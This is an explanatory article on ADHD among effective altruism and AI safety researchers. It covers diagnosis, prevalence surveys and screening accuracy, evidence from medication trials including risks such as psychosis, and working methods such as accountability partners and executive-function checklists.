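# Working with ADHD in effective altruism and AI safety research

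## What ADHD is and how it shows in research work

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a lasting pattern of inattention, hyperactivity or impulsivity that begins in childhood and impairs daily life. It often persists into adulthood, when it can appear more as trouble planning, starting and finishing tasks than as restlessness. How much these difficulties affect a person depends partly on their job.

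Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited time and money. AI safety research, which shares many people and funders with EA, aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers in both fields tend to work on open-ended questions without knowing beforehand whether there is a good answer, and they decide most of what they do on a given day. The paper or report may be months off. Supervision can be limited. MATS Research, which runs a mentored fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found organisations short of senior people to mentor juniors. Many newcomers hold fellowships or grants that last a few months and then apply for the next one, so their hard deadlines are often for applications rather than for the research itself.

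### The diagnosis

Clinicians diagnose ADHD from one of two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 or the World Health Organization's ICD-11. DSM-5 has two lists of nine symptoms. One covers inattention (careless mistakes, wandering attention, unfinished tasks, lost belongings) and the other covers hyperactivity and impulsivity (fidgeting, interrupting, an inability to wait). An adult needs at least five symptoms from one of the lists (a child needs six), lasting six months or more. Several must have been present before the age of twelve. The symptoms must also appear in more than one setting, such as home and work, get in the way of the person's life, and not be better explained by another mental disorder. ICD-11's criteria are now close to those in DSM-5. They are less prescriptive about thresholds than ICD-10's and include milder cases, according to *Attention deficit hyperactivity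 disorder*, a chapter by Ridout, O'Shea and colleagues in England's national survey of adult mental health.

The symptoms all involve executive function, the mental skills people use to plan, start, monitor and finish what they intend to do. A researcher revising a section of a paper has to recall where the argument stood, choose a next step, leave a new message unopened, notice when she has drifted into a side question, and come back. Someone with ADHD may understand the paper well and still fail at any of these steps. Psychologists call such failures executive dysfunction, which isn't a diagnosis and can have other causes, such as a week of bad sleep.

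### What else it could be

Nearly everyone puts off unpleasant work, but ordinary procrastination is usually limited to particular tasks and does fairly little harm. ADHD affects many areas of a person's life and goes back to childhood. Depression tends to come in episodes, so concentration that worsens and recovers with a person's mood suggests depression. In anxiety, worry takes up the attention that the work needs. Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by work, and it follows a period when the person worked well. If a researcher concentrated well for ten years and now can't, the cause is probably something other than ADHD.

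These distinctions are harder to apply in a clinic than to describe. An adult has to remember what being eleven was like, and a clever child in a well-ordered school may have left no record of difficulty. Other conditions can also look similar. Ridout and colleagues point out that depression, bipolar disorder and generalised anxiety can all disrupt concentration or cause agitation, so professionals miss ADHD in adults or mistake it for something else. If they treat only the other condition, the treatment may not work.

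ADHD often occurs alongside anxiety or depression. Lynette Bye, a productivity coach who wrote on the EA Forum about her own late diagnosis, cites a meta-analysis in which about half of people with ADHD also had anxiety and between 18% and 53% had depression. One condition can worsen another. Someone who keeps missing deadlines has reason to be anxious about the next one, and someone who never does what she meant to do may come to think badly of herself, which is a symptom of depression. Bye suggests, as her own guess, asking a clinician about ADHD when poor focus and tiredness outweigh low mood, when the poor focus continues after the mood lifts, or when the bad feelings are mainly about work. A therapist advised her that treatment should generally address all the conditions together.

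### Six people who found out late

For the same post, Bye collected the stories of six people diagnosed with ADHD as adults, including herself. She describes them as intelligent and high-performing, and she focused on the inattentive form of ADHD because it is the easiest to miss. She doesn't explain how she found the other five, and she didn't interview anyone without ADHD. The stories are therefore poor evidence of how common these experiences are, though they are good evidence of what ADHD can feel like.

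Bye based the interviews on the questions in a typical ADHD questionnaire. All six people had trouble getting started, staying focused and finishing. Starting was hard even on tasks they enjoyed once they had begun. One woman tried to work on a project for nine months and got so little done that her manager assumed she didn't consider it one of her projects. After a weekend away from a draft, Bye can't remember what she had planned to write, so she switches to something easier and loses hours. High standards made the problem worse for some. One interviewee rejected every possible opening sentence until midnight, when they had to start writing or go without sleep.

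Bye found it hard to tell trouble starting apart from trouble staying focused. One person described a day in timed blocks of work. They spent the first block on the internet. In the second, they closed the previous day's windows, finally looked at the notebook, saw that they only had to copy its contents into a document, and ran out of time. After a break the cycle began again. Interviewees most often had difficulty with work that took a lot of thought, rather than with dull work. Several named daydreaming or mental restlessness as their worst distraction, which is some evidence against the theory that ADHD is just an effect of phone use.

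Some interviewees also had trouble finishing work. One began a post in 2020 and wrote at least three drafts but still hadn't published it. Another hired people to do citations and polishing, which otherwise didn't get done. The same person had an EA Forum post that had been nearly ready for two months and needed only a contribution from one more person.

Almost all of them told Bye, unprompted, that they couldn't do open-ended work until a deadline was close or somebody was holding them to account. They finished hiring rounds and events because other people were counting on the date, but didn't do the optional evaluation afterwards. One man said that at school, an essay due the next morning had at least made him spend the night writing, but at work he could always tell himself he would make more progress next week. A couple of people said they experience time as "now" and "not now", and don't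 plan for anything that is "not now", so a paper with no due date can sit indefinitely. Bye's own examples of work that might never get done are writing a post and doing an independent research project, and a large part of the jobs in EA and AI safety involve this kind of work.

The six differed on other questions. Half made frequent careless mistakes. Most no longer forgot appointments because they had learned to write everything down. Everyone reported being disorganised, but one person meant a messy room, another meant unrealistic plans, and another meant being unable to break down a chore such as renewing a licence. Five had frequent mood swings, which are not among the diagnostic criteria. People with ADHD also differ in where they can work. Bye needs to be alone, while others have told her they focus better in a café or a library. All six said that stimulants, the main class of ADHD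 medication, helped them focus.

### Doesn't everyone have this?

A commenter on the post objected that trouble starting, focusing and finishing is "universally relatable", and that Bye should have interviewed people without ADHD to find out which experiences are specific to the condition. The commenter also warned that people with ordinary struggles might come to think of themselves as diseased, receive treatment they don't need, and add to the load on health services.

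Bye conceded much of this. As she understands it, ADHD symptoms are roughly normally distributed in the population, with no natural gap between people who have the disorder and people who don't. She would rather people could say that they struggle more than average with these symptoms, but doctors require a diagnosis before they will prescribe medication. She also finds the DSM-5 criteria vague because they rely heavily on whether a symptom occurs "often" without defining how often that is. Ideally, she thinks, patients would hear the risks and decide about medication for themselves. Failing that, she would like clearer thresholds for impairment.

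Another reader concluded from the stories that she did not have ADHD, because what stopped her from working seemed quite different. A second, who has a diagnosis, had trouble believing he was very unusual. A third was startled to learn that the experiences weren't normal, and mentioned working from a train station that day to avoid the distractions at home.

Bye seems right about the continuum, but that doesn't answer the objection. Blood pressure also lies on a continuum, and doctors can still treat too many or too few people for it. The commenter is right that six interviews without a comparison group can't show where the line should go. Whether clinicians overdiagnose ADHD is a separate question, and the answer may depend on the country. In England, 1.8% of adults told Ridout and colleagues that a professional had diagnosed them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which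 writes the country's clinical guidelines, estimates that around 3–4% of adults have ADHD, according to Newswav's *Almost 2.5 million people in England likely to have ADHD, data shows*. On those figures, about half of English adults with ADHD have no diagnosis. Medical Xpress' *ADHD may be underdiagnosed in adults across England, study finds* (2026) describes research led from University College London and Liverpool that also suggests underdiagnosis. In the United States, though, London, Monnat and Gutin (2025), in *Self-Reported ADHD Diagnosis Status Among Working-Age Adults in the United States*, estimated that 13.9% of adults under 65 had ever been diagnosed. That is hard to reconcile with a true rate of 3–4%, so an American reader has more reason than an English one to share the commenter's worry.

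### How common it is in the field

One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, asserted that "a lot of AI safety researchers have ADHD". The commenter reasoned that many of them are young and had always succeeded without strong routines, so they had never built any or sought a diagnosis. This is a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on data.

The closest thing to a test is a survey that Brandizzi, Cadavero and Vagni (2025) presented as a conference poster in Bonn, *Neurodivergence in AI Research*. Of 408 AI professionals, 41.2% reported ADHD symptoms and 20.8% reported high rates of autistic traits. The researchers call both figures substantially higher than prevalence estimates for the general population. The sample covered AI professionals in general, and the published abstract gives no separate figures for people who work on safety. The 41.2% is also hard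 to interpret because the researchers write only that they surveyed people online with "standardized measures", without naming an ADHD scale, a cut-off or a method of recruitment. They also give no ADHD figure for their comparison group of 72 academics from other fields.

The comparison with prevalence is a mistake in any case, because reporting symptoms is different from having the disorder. How different can be worked out for the Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale, a common screening scale (a short questionnaire that flags people who may have a condition but does not diagnose it). It asks how often, over the past six months, a person has had trouble

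- wrapping up the details of a project,
- getting things in order,
- remembering appointments,
- starting a task that needs a lot of thought,
- sitting still, or
- slowing down, as if "driven by a motor".

A person screens positive with four answers above the set frequency. According to the published figures Ridout and colleagues give, the screen flags 68.7% of people with ADHD (its sensitivity) and returns a negative result for 99.5% of people without it (its specificity).

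Suppose that 3.5% of adults have ADHD, the middle of the English estimate. Then 35 people in 1,000 have it, and the scale flags 68.7% of them, or about 24. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 965, or about 5. About 24 of the 29 people who screen positive would have ADHD, so a positive result would be strong evidence of it.

When Ridout and colleagues put the six questions to a sample of the English public in 2023–24, 139 in every 1,000 people screened positive, far more than the predicted 29. If the prevalence and sensitivity figures are about right, the specificity figure must be too high.

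| Of 1,000 adults, 35 of them with ADHD | Published accuracy | At the rate found in England |
|---|---|---|
| Screen positive | 29 | 139 |
| Screen positive and have ADHD | 24 | 24 |
| Chance that a positive screen means ADHD | 83% | 17% |

Ridout and colleagues also cite a higher prevalence, 6.76%, which includes adults regardless of the age at which their symptoms began. Even at that prevalence, only a third of the people who screened positive would have ADHD. The scale has no questions about childhood, impairment or whether symptoms appear in more than one setting, which are the criteria that distinguish ADHD from six months of temporary difficulties. People with other conditions often screen positive too. The rate was 38.5% among people with a common mental health condition such as depression or anxiety, against 7.2% among everyone else. The scale also misses people, because someone who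 only had trouble starting, finishing and organising would score three and screen negative. All six of Bye's interviewees had those difficulties.

If Brandizzi and colleagues used this scale and its usual cut-off, which is a guess, their 41.2% should be compared with the 14.1% of employed working-age people in England who screen positive. The rate among AI professionals would then be about three times the ordinary rate, rather than the roughly twelve times suggested by a comparison with prevalence. Distress could explain much of the gap, but at English rates it couldn't explain all of it, since even a sample made up entirely of people with depression or anxiety would reach only 38.5%. Recruitment might explain the rest, because people who suspect they have ADHD are presumably keener than others to fill in a questionnaire about neurodivergence, the umbrella term for minds that work differently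 from the majority's. ADHD may also actually be more common in AI work, but the survey can't separate these possibilities.

Brandizzi and colleagues' poster also examined stress, using path analysis, a method that estimates the strength of links among several variables. Among the AI professionals, high stress was associated with more depression and anxiety, and the traits that raised stress were autistic ones (difficulty with social communication, rigid behaviour and sensory sensitivity). Once the model included those traits, ADHD symptoms affected distress mostly indirectly. *Neurodivergence and well-being*, a study of 2,157 people from a probability sample of Dutch households, found lower life satisfaction and more stress among respondents with ADHD as well as among those with autism. The two findings are compatible because many people have traits of both conditions, and a model that includes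 both divides the effect between them. Path analysis also assumes the direction of each link, so it can't establish whether stress causes depression or depression causes stress.

Surveys of neighbouring groups give lower numbers, mostly because their questions are about a condition, not symptoms. Newman and colleagues (2025) cite a 2022 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 10.6% of developers reported a concentration or memory disorder such as ADHD. The readership of the blog Slate Star Codex overlaps with both EA and AI safety. In its *SSC Survey Results* (2018), 717 of 8,077 respondents (8.9%) had a professional diagnosis, and another 860 had diagnosed themselves. Those readers chose to respond, and the 8.9% figure is eight years old, but it is no higher than the rate London and colleagues later found among American adults. The charity Rethink Wellbeing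 asks about diagnoses in its *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* and has promised to publish the results on the EA Forum. Its respondents are also volunteers, so the results may not represent the EA community as a whole.

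## What medication does and does not do

Doctors prescribe two types of stimulant for ADHD, methylphenidate (such as Ritalin) and amphetamines (such as Adderall and Vyvanse). The main non-stimulants are atomoxetine and guanfacine. Doctors also sometimes prescribe bupropion, an antidepressant, or modafinil, which promotes wakefulness.

### How the drugs act

Brain cells signal to one another by releasing chemicals such as dopamine and norepinephrine, then take much of them back in through proteins called transporters. Methylphenidate and the amphetamines block the transporters for both chemicals, so more of each stays outside the cells, where it can act. Amphetamines also increase the release of dopamine. Atomoxetine blocks the norepinephrine transporter, and guanfacine acts on a type of norepinephrine receptor. It is less clear how these effects help a person finish a piece of work. *The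 dopamine hypothesis for ADHD* (MacDonald, Kleppe and colleagues, 2024) raises the possibility that stimulants make the task at hand seem more important and reduce interference from the brain network that is active when the mind wanders.

Forum posts often give a simpler account, in which people with ADHD are short of dopamine. Lynette Bye writes that "ADHD brains have low dopamine", and that without stimulants she will always have to work harder than someone who has more of it. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed over forty years of research and concluded that dopamine is involved in ADHD, but that there is limited evidence of a shortage. The fact that stimulants work doesn't prove one, since they also improve attention in healthy children. (Coffee wakes people up, and nobody concludes that they had a caffeine deficiency.)

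Brain scans have also given conflicting results about dopamine in ADHD. According to *A comprehensive overview of the biological foundations of ADHD*, some researchers have found fewer dopamine receptors or transporters in people with ADHD, others have found no clear difference, and one group found more transporters. In one study, patients didn't differ significantly from controls before treatment, but had more transporters after twelve months on methylphenidate. Researchers who scan people already on medication could therefore mistake an effect of the drug for a cause of the disorder.

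### What the trials found

The broadest comparison of treatments for adults is by Ostinelli, Schulze and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of pharmacological, psychological, and neurostimulatory interventions for ADHD*. They pooled 113 randomised trials with 14,887 formally diagnosed participants. They used network meta-analysis, which can compare two treatments that no trial has compared directly, as long as trials have compared each with the same third option, such as a placebo.

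The trials used different questionnaires, so Ostinelli and colleagues converted the results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference. This is the gap between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. After about 12 weeks, people on stimulants had average symptom scores 0.39 standard deviations lower than people on placebo when participants rated themselves, and 0.61 lower when clinicians rated them.

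If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means the average person on a stimulant has milder symptoms than about 65% of people on placebo, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect. A randomly chosen person on a stimulant would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen person on placebo about 61% of the time. On the clinicians' ratings, these figures rise to 73% and 67%. Bye quotes an older and larger effect, 0.73, which she compares to gaining 11 IQ points. By the same conversion, the newer estimates correspond to about 6 to 9 points.

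| Compared with placebo | Stimulants | Atomoxetine |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms at about 12 weeks, self-rated | 0.39 lower | 0.38 lower |
| Symptoms at about 12 weeks, clinician-rated | 0.61 lower | 0.51 lower |
| Trouble regulating emotions at about 12 weeks | 0.38 lower | 0.36 lower |
| Odds of leaving the trial for any reason | no clear difference | 1.43 times as high |
| Odds of leaving because of side effects | 2.15 times as high | 2.43 times as high |

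Guanfacine and modafinil did not clearly reduce symptoms more than placebo. Bupropion did, but only when Ostinelli and colleagues limited their analysis of self-ratings to the most rigorous trials.

Few trials had usable data beyond 12 weeks, which is about the length of a short fellowship. Seventeen had data near 26 weeks, and five near 52. At 26 weeks, stimulants still did better than placebo on clinicians' ratings but not on patients' own. At 52 weeks there was no evidence that they reduced the core symptoms, though with so few trials a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. Ostinelli and colleagues also found no evidence at 12 weeks that medication improved adults' quality of life or their processing speed, which was the measure used to assess executive dysfunction, but only 349 people had taken part in the processing-speed trials.

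### Who paid for the trials, and what they left out

Therapeutics Initiative's *ADHD in adults*, a bulletin for doctors in British Columbia, is much more sceptical about these drugs. It cites a 2022 Cochrane systematic review of long-acting methylphenidate, in which the median trial lasted eight weeks and 90% of participants were in industry-funded trials. The review rated the evidence for a small-to-moderate benefit as "very low-certainty". Patients can also often guess from a dry mouth or jitteriness that they have the real drug, and may then rate themselves as better because they expect to be.

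Industry funding probably doesn't explain the benefit. When Ostinelli and colleagues left out the industry-sponsored trials, their results hardly changed, and in the trials at low risk of bias the self-rated effect of stimulants was 0.43, slightly higher than in the main analysis. It is harder to rule out that participants reported improvement because they guessed they were on the drug, since stimulants also cause telltale side effects such as dry mouth in publicly funded trials.

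The bigger problem for researchers is that the trials rarely measured work outcomes. The Cochrane review found that methylphenidate had no effect on days missed from work, but attendance is a poor measure of research productivity. The woman in Bye's post who got almost nothing done on a project for nine months could have been at her desk every day. The trials give good reason to expect fewer symptoms for a few months, but almost no information about whether medication helps people finish papers.

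### Accidents, substance misuse and suicidal behaviour

Some outcomes are too rare for a short trial to detect. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries*, used Swedish national registers to imitate a trial, a method called target trial emulation. Among 148,581 people with a new ADHD diagnosis, they compared starting medication within three months, and staying on it, with not starting. They followed people for up to two years and used statistical weights to make the groups comparable in age, education, other illnesses and earlier medical care.

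| First events per 1,000 people per year | Medication | No medication |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal behaviour | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Substance misuse | 58.7 | 69.1 |
| Transport accidents | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Criminal convictions | 65.1 | 76.1 |
| Accidental injuries | 88.5 | 90.1 |

All the differences except the one for injuries were statistically significant. Medication was associated with a 17% lower rate of suicidal behaviour, or two to three fewer people per 1,000 each year. Half the participants were under 18, so the averages are an imperfect guide for working researchers. Adults aged 25 and over had a larger reduction in substance misuse than younger people (17% against 8%), but no clear reduction in repeated suicidal behaviour.

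People who take up treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that registers don't record, such as the severity of their ADHD. As a check, Zhang and colleagues compared the groups on type 1 diabetes, which ADHD medication shouldn't affect, and found no significant difference. This makes it less likely that a general difference in health or support explains the results, but it can't rule out a difference in severity.

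### What people who take it report

Four of Bye's six interviewees said medication worked quite well. One of them, Richard, used to find the first five minutes of a task a huge effort, and Adderall made it much easier to force himself through them. Another, Anisha, can now write down a task that comes up and go back to what she was doing. Bye no longer agonises over each word when she writes. She estimates that medication has improved her general quality of life by more than 25%, though she thinks she must be an outlier.

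The other two had more mixed results. One tried a single drug, which helped her focus but blunted her emotions and made her lose an unhealthy amount of weight. The other still had "to fight the rabbit hole" while on medication. Being able to concentrate doesn't guarantee concentrating on the right task, so a researcher on medication can still spend an afternoon on a side question. Bye advises combining medication with coping strategies, but doesn't think the strategies can replace medication.

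Medication helps some people much less. One commenter on her post had tried three drugs at two doses each without success. Another didn't find medication much help in getting things done and was uneasy about taking stimulants for years. An author on LessWrong tried about six drugs without finding one that was sustainable long term. Without medication, this author finds it nearly impossible to sit through a book or a lecture, and got through almost every class by asking questions about problem sets in office hours.

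These accounts don't contradict the trials. An average effect of 0.39 could mean that everyone improves a little, or that some people improve a lot and others not at all. Ostinelli and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to groups. Bye's interviews can't show how often medication works well, since people who do well on it are probably more eager to talk about it.

Someone who has found a drug that works still has to keep getting it. Stimulants are controlled drugs, and the extra rules for getting them are hard on people who struggle with errands. One complaint on LessWrong is about a pharmacy whose app doesn't handle refills of controlled drugs, so the patient has to phone or go in. The patient has sometimes gone without medication as a result, which makes it harder to remember to phone.

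### "It helps me focus, so I must have ADHD"

A therapist told Bye that they sometimes suggest trying a stimulant, such as a friend's pill, to see what happens. Bye passes on the idea, notes that it may be illegal, and says a strong response makes a diagnosis worth pursuing. People could easily mistake the response for the diagnosis itself.

People without ADHD often feel helped by stimulants too, so feeling helped is not a reliable test for ADHD. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found that the drug made volunteers feel better but had no effect on their cognition. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, healthy men reported less fatigue on methylphenidate and remembered more a day later. *The implications of Methylphenidate use by healthy medical students and doctors* reports that a single dose can also make a maths task seem more interesting and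 exciting to healthy people. A tired researcher without ADHD who noticed these effects could easily conclude that she had it.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) examined how medication affects the work itself. In each of four sessions, at least a week apart, 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 with no history of psychiatric illness took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which. They then solved puzzles that involved choosing, from 10 or 12 items of differing weight and value, the most valuable set that would fit in a knapsack with a weight limit. Repeatedly adding whichever item looks best often gives a poor answer, so it helps to search systematically.

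On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, people worked longer and moved more items in and out of the knapsack. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. But all three drugs reduced the value gained per move. People found the best solution about as often as on placebo, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. Their first full knapsack was also more random, which suggests they were searching less systematically. People who were more productive than average on placebo tended to fall below average on methylphenidate, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. Regression to the mean alone would have brought the two groups closer together, not reversed their order.

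Therapeutics Initiative cites this experiment to support its claim that stimulants don't improve, and may impair, thinking in adults with ADHD. The experiment can't support that claim, because none of the volunteers were known to have ADHD. They also took single doses at the high end of clinical practice, whereas a doctor can adjust a patient's dose over weeks. The experiment is better evidence about a healthy colleague who borrows a pill before a deadline, and who may put in more effort without producing better work.

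Trying a friend's pill is a weak test for ADHD, as a rough calculation shows. Bye cites a trial in which methylphenidate reduced symptoms in 76% of patients with ADHD, and placebo did so in 19%. Suppose again that 3.5% of adults have ADHD, and that people without it respond to the drug at the 19% placebo rate. Out of 1,000 adults, about 27 with ADHD and 183 without it would feel helped, so only about one in eight of those helped would have ADHD. That share would be higher among people who already suspect they have ADHD, but healthy people probably respond more often than 19% of the time, which would lower it. A bad response doesn't rule out ADHD either, since some patients have to try several drugs.

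Taking someone else's stimulants isn't safe, either. Bowman and colleagues had a clinician examine each volunteer before giving them any capsules, and they excluded people with heart conditions, high blood pressure, glaucoma or a family history of sudden cardiac death. A friend who shares a pill won't do this screening. Poor concentration can also be an early sign of a psychotic illness. *A Narrative Review Exploring Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Patients with Early Psychosis* notes that people sometimes have a first psychotic episode soon after starting a stimulant for what looked like ADHD. In many countries, including the United States and Britain, it is also a crime to give someone else your stimulants.

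### Psychosis

The most serious worry is psychosis or mania in people taking high doses of amphetamines. HealthDay's *Rx Amphetamine Use Linked to Increased Odds of Psychosis, Mania* (2024) describes a study by Lauren Moran of McLean Hospital and colleagues in the American Journal of Psychiatry. They compared 1,374 people aged 16 to 35, hospitalized with a first episode of psychosis or mania, with 2,748 psychiatric inpatients who had other conditions, mostly depression or anxiety. People who had taken a prescription amphetamine in the past month had 2.68 times the odds of psychosis or mania, and those on high doses had 5.28 times the odds, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. A high dose was more than the equivalent of 30 mg of dextroamphetamine a day, or 40 mg of Adderall. Methylphenidate was not linked to higher odds.

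Harvard Gazette's *High doses of Adderall may increase psychosis risk* (2024) adds that 81% of the cases could have been avoided if the patients had not been on the high dose. That figure follows from the odds ratio of 5.28 and holds only if the drug caused all the extra cases.

An earlier study by Moran's team can show how common the problem is, because it followed 221,846 young people on stimulants instead of starting with people already in hospital. *Amphetamines* reports that 0.21% of those on amphetamines had a new episode of psychosis (about 1 in 470), against 0.10% of those on methylphenidate (about 1 in 1,050). High doses roughly doubled the odds found for amphetamine users as a whole, so the risk at high doses might be around 0.4%, or 1 in 240. This estimate is crude because it combines two different groups of patients.

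Some of these people may have been developing psychosis before they took any medication, and sought help for poor concentration that was an early sign of it. But amphetamine can cause psychosis. In early experiments described in *Amphetamine-induced psychosis*, researchers gave healthy volunteers increasing doses until they became psychotic, often after 100 to 300 mg, and the symptoms went away within six days. It is still uncertain how much of the risk at prescribed doses comes from the drug. These averages can't be used to estimate the risk for someone who has had psychosis or mania before.

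### Blood pressure, tolerance and creativity

Stimulants can raise blood pressure and heart rate. Ostinelli and colleagues cite studies of up to 14 years of use in which the risk of high blood pressure rose with cumulative use, especially at high doses. The evidence on cardiovascular disease itself is more reassuring. Therapeutics Initiative cites a meta-analysis that found no statistically significant link, although the researchers couldn't exclude a modest increase in risk.

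Tolerance means that the same dose does less over time. Some of Bye's interviewees noticed it when they took medication every day, while others took it every working day and didn't mention the problem. The extra dopamine transporters that appeared after a year on methylphenidate could be one cause, since they would clear dopamine faster. But some evidence suggests that the drugs keep working. The manufacturer of lisdexamfetamine, a long-acting amphetamine, ran a trial with 116 people who had responded to the drug and taken it for at least six months. Those who switched to placebo reported worse symptoms than those who stayed on the drug. However, Therapeutics Initiative describes this as a trial of amphetamine withdrawal, and withdrawal could itself have made people feel worse for a while.

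Raising the dose to make up for tolerance has limits. *Pharmacological interventions for ADHD* (Nourredine, Jurek and colleagues, 2026) combined 45 adult trials and found that the benefit of amphetamines levelled off at higher doses, while more people dropped out because of side effects. It found no levelling off for methylphenidate, possibly because few trials had tested high doses.

Most of what has been written about medication's effect on creativity is opinion. A psychiatry resident who has ADHD and occasionally takes stimulants wrote on LessWrong that creativity and mental flexibility suffer somewhat, but also reported doing some of their most creative writing on methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine. Another commenter replied that people on these drugs may not notice what they have lost. A researcher could check for an effect by saving work from days on and off the drug and asking a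 colleague to judge it without knowing which is which.

### Do stimulants "borrow from the future"?

When asked whether prescription amphetamines "borrow from the future", as people often say, the resident answered "not really, or at least not in a meaningful sense". They did list some short-term drawbacks: tiredness and anxiety as the drug wears off, worse sleep with less of the dreaming (REM) stage, and sometimes a need for extra sleep on days without it. Another commenter sleeps worse after taking the drug, and using it too often leaves them exhausted for weeks.

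For some people, the phrase is accurate over days or weeks. Therapeutics Initiative also lists insomnia as significantly more common on methylphenidate than on placebo. Someone who gets four extra hours of writing on Tuesday and then can't sleep may well lose as many on Wednesday.

A more frightening concern is that stimulants cause lasting damage to the brain. The resident said that animal studies show oxidative damage (chemical harm to cells), but that nobody has demonstrated it in humans at therapeutic doses. The person who had asked the question fairly objected that the discussion they had read considered hardly any outcome except Parkinson's disease. There is no good evidence that prescribed stimulants cause lasting harm of this kind, but trials that last a few months could hardly detect it. Keeping people on placebo for years would be unethical and expensive, so Ostinelli and colleagues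 suggest randomised discontinuation trials, in which some long-term users stop the drug and others continue.

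## Deadlines, working methods and accommodations

People with ADHD often rely on external structure, such as deadlines, check-ins, reminders and company, to help them act on their intentions. A long research project has little of this structure unless somebody adds it, and Bye's interviewees struggled to do open-ended work without it.

### Why a promise works better than a plan

A researcher who plans to write her methods section this week loses nothing today by leaving it until tomorrow, and she can make the same choice again tomorrow. If she has promised it to a colleague who has set aside Thursday afternoon to read it, a delay wastes the colleague's time. The promise also settles details that the plan left open, such as how much she has to finish and when she has to start. A deadline she sets for herself is weaker because she can move it without anyone noticing.

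A check-in does the same for a smaller piece of work. She tells someone what she will do in the next hour, then reports an hour later whether she did it. Company can help even if she promises nothing. Damon Sasi, a therapist who writes about executive function on the EA Forum, thinks an unpleasant task feels safer with a trusted person nearby, even one who can't help with it. He distinguishes this from the fear of looking bad, which puts many people off. Someone who dreads admitting that she has done nothing may start cancelling her check-ins, and would do better with a friend who works at the same table.

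### Eight places to get stuck

Sasi's sequence of posts, Procedural Executive Function, divides doing something on purpose into eight skills, in roughly the order people need them. He wants readers to find out which skill is failing before they choose a remedy.

The first skill is planning and prioritising. An action begins as a "notion", a passing thought that one could or should do something, and the person then has to decide whether she wants to do it. Sasi points out that "I want to write a paper" can mean that she wants to write it, wants it to exist, wants to be someone who writes papers, or wants other people to see her that way. Only the first of these helps much when she sits down to work. The second skill is starting. Sasi thinks people most often fail here because the next step is hard to imagine or because they expect it to be painful.

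The next three skills keep a person on task. Sasi's example is a student whose friend sends her a link while she is writing an essay. Self-monitoring is noticing that she has stopped working on the essay, which might happen as the link loads or an hour later. Impulse control is deciding whether to follow the link. Emotional control is weighing her boredom and curiosity against her wish to be finished, without suppressing any of them or simply acting on the strongest.

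The last three skills help when the work itself gets difficult. Organisation means having files, notes and lists that make the next step obvious. Working memory holds the few things she can think about at once, often put at about four, so writing one down makes room for another. Flexible thinking means finding another approach when the first one fails, such as asking a colleague or skipping a paragraph and coming back to it.

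Sasi's most useful claim is that people often get distracted because they don't know what to do next, find that uncomfortable, and look for something easier. Sometimes a noise or a message does pull them away from their work. But when the cause is uncertainty about the next step, making that step clearer might help. Blocking websites won't help much, because they will find something else to do.

This doesn't fit everything Bye's interviewees described, since daydreaming can interrupt work that is clear. Sasi drew on his therapy work, his reading and some informal surveys, and he hasn't tested the eight-part model as a whole. The model would also be hard to refute. When he found little evidence that training working memory improves executive function in people without a relevant diagnosis, he replied that improving one skill may not show if another is the bottleneck. That could be true, but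 the same argument would explain away almost any disappointing result. The sequence is more useful as a checklist for someone who is stuck than as a theory of ADHD.

### Off Road and the "parts" objection

The sequence grew out of Off Road, a project for students in EA who were struggling at university. Gavin and Damon Sasi ran it on a small grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund. Gavin knew nine people in EA who were thinking of dropping out or had lasting mental health problems they associated with university, and he suspected that executive dysfunction was a neglected cause.

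They designed a survey to test this suspicion, and 74 students replied. They couldn't tell from it how common the problem was, because they had sought out people who were struggling. They also later regretted not separating procrastination from executive dysfunction. Students listed things that had helped them before, including deadlines, study partners, bets with friends, website blockers, therapy and medication. Gavin and Damon then offered to pair them up as accountability partners, though they admitted that they had "no particular evidence base for this". Sasi, writing as Daystar Eld (2022), also published interviews in *Off Road* with people who had dropped out, and concluded that it helps to know the alternatives and to feel emotionally supported. Off Road has since become part of Rethink Wellbeing.

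In the post announcing the project, Sasi wrote that executive dysfunction can be a signal from "one or more of your parts" that a person is on the wrong path. The idea that a mind consists of parts with their own wishes is central to Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy. A commenter objected that the post treated this idea as uncontroversial. The commenter had heard from a therapist that Internal Family Systems can be extremely harmful when done badly, and worried that students would take it for the consensus view and not look for other kinds of help. Sasi replied that he used "parts" only as a way of talking about inner conflict, and could just as well have written that the person isn't fully convinced. The post now includes a note that these ideas are not consensus views and don't work for everyone.

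The commenter was right about the post, but the objection barely weakens the sequence, since people can write down the next step without a theory of parts. Sasi's advice to ask first whether you really want to do the task is a bigger problem for readers with ADHD. Bye's interviewees had trouble starting even on work they enjoyed. After a month of failing to start, someone like that could conclude that she doesn't care about her research and give up a project she wanted to do.

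### Medication first, methods second

Sasi leaves medication out because it is outside his expertise, but Fernando Borretti's *Notes on Managing ADHD* puts it first. Borretti could carry out most of the methods in the post only after starting stimulants, and describes progress as a ladder: medication made it possible to check a to-do list every morning, and the list made other habits possible because Borretti no longer had to remember them. Borretti doesn't think medication is enough on its own, and says that taking Ritalin with no plan for the day "doesn't work".

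Borretti keeps a to-do list open on the left third of the screen so that active projects stay in view, does the most dreaded task early in the day, and turns off notifications and checks messages at set times instead. Borretti also adds small chores to the list as soon as they come to mind, so that they aren't forgotten after an interruption. Borretti warns against putting off the real work by completing a hundred tiny chores in a day, and against programmers building their own to-do app.

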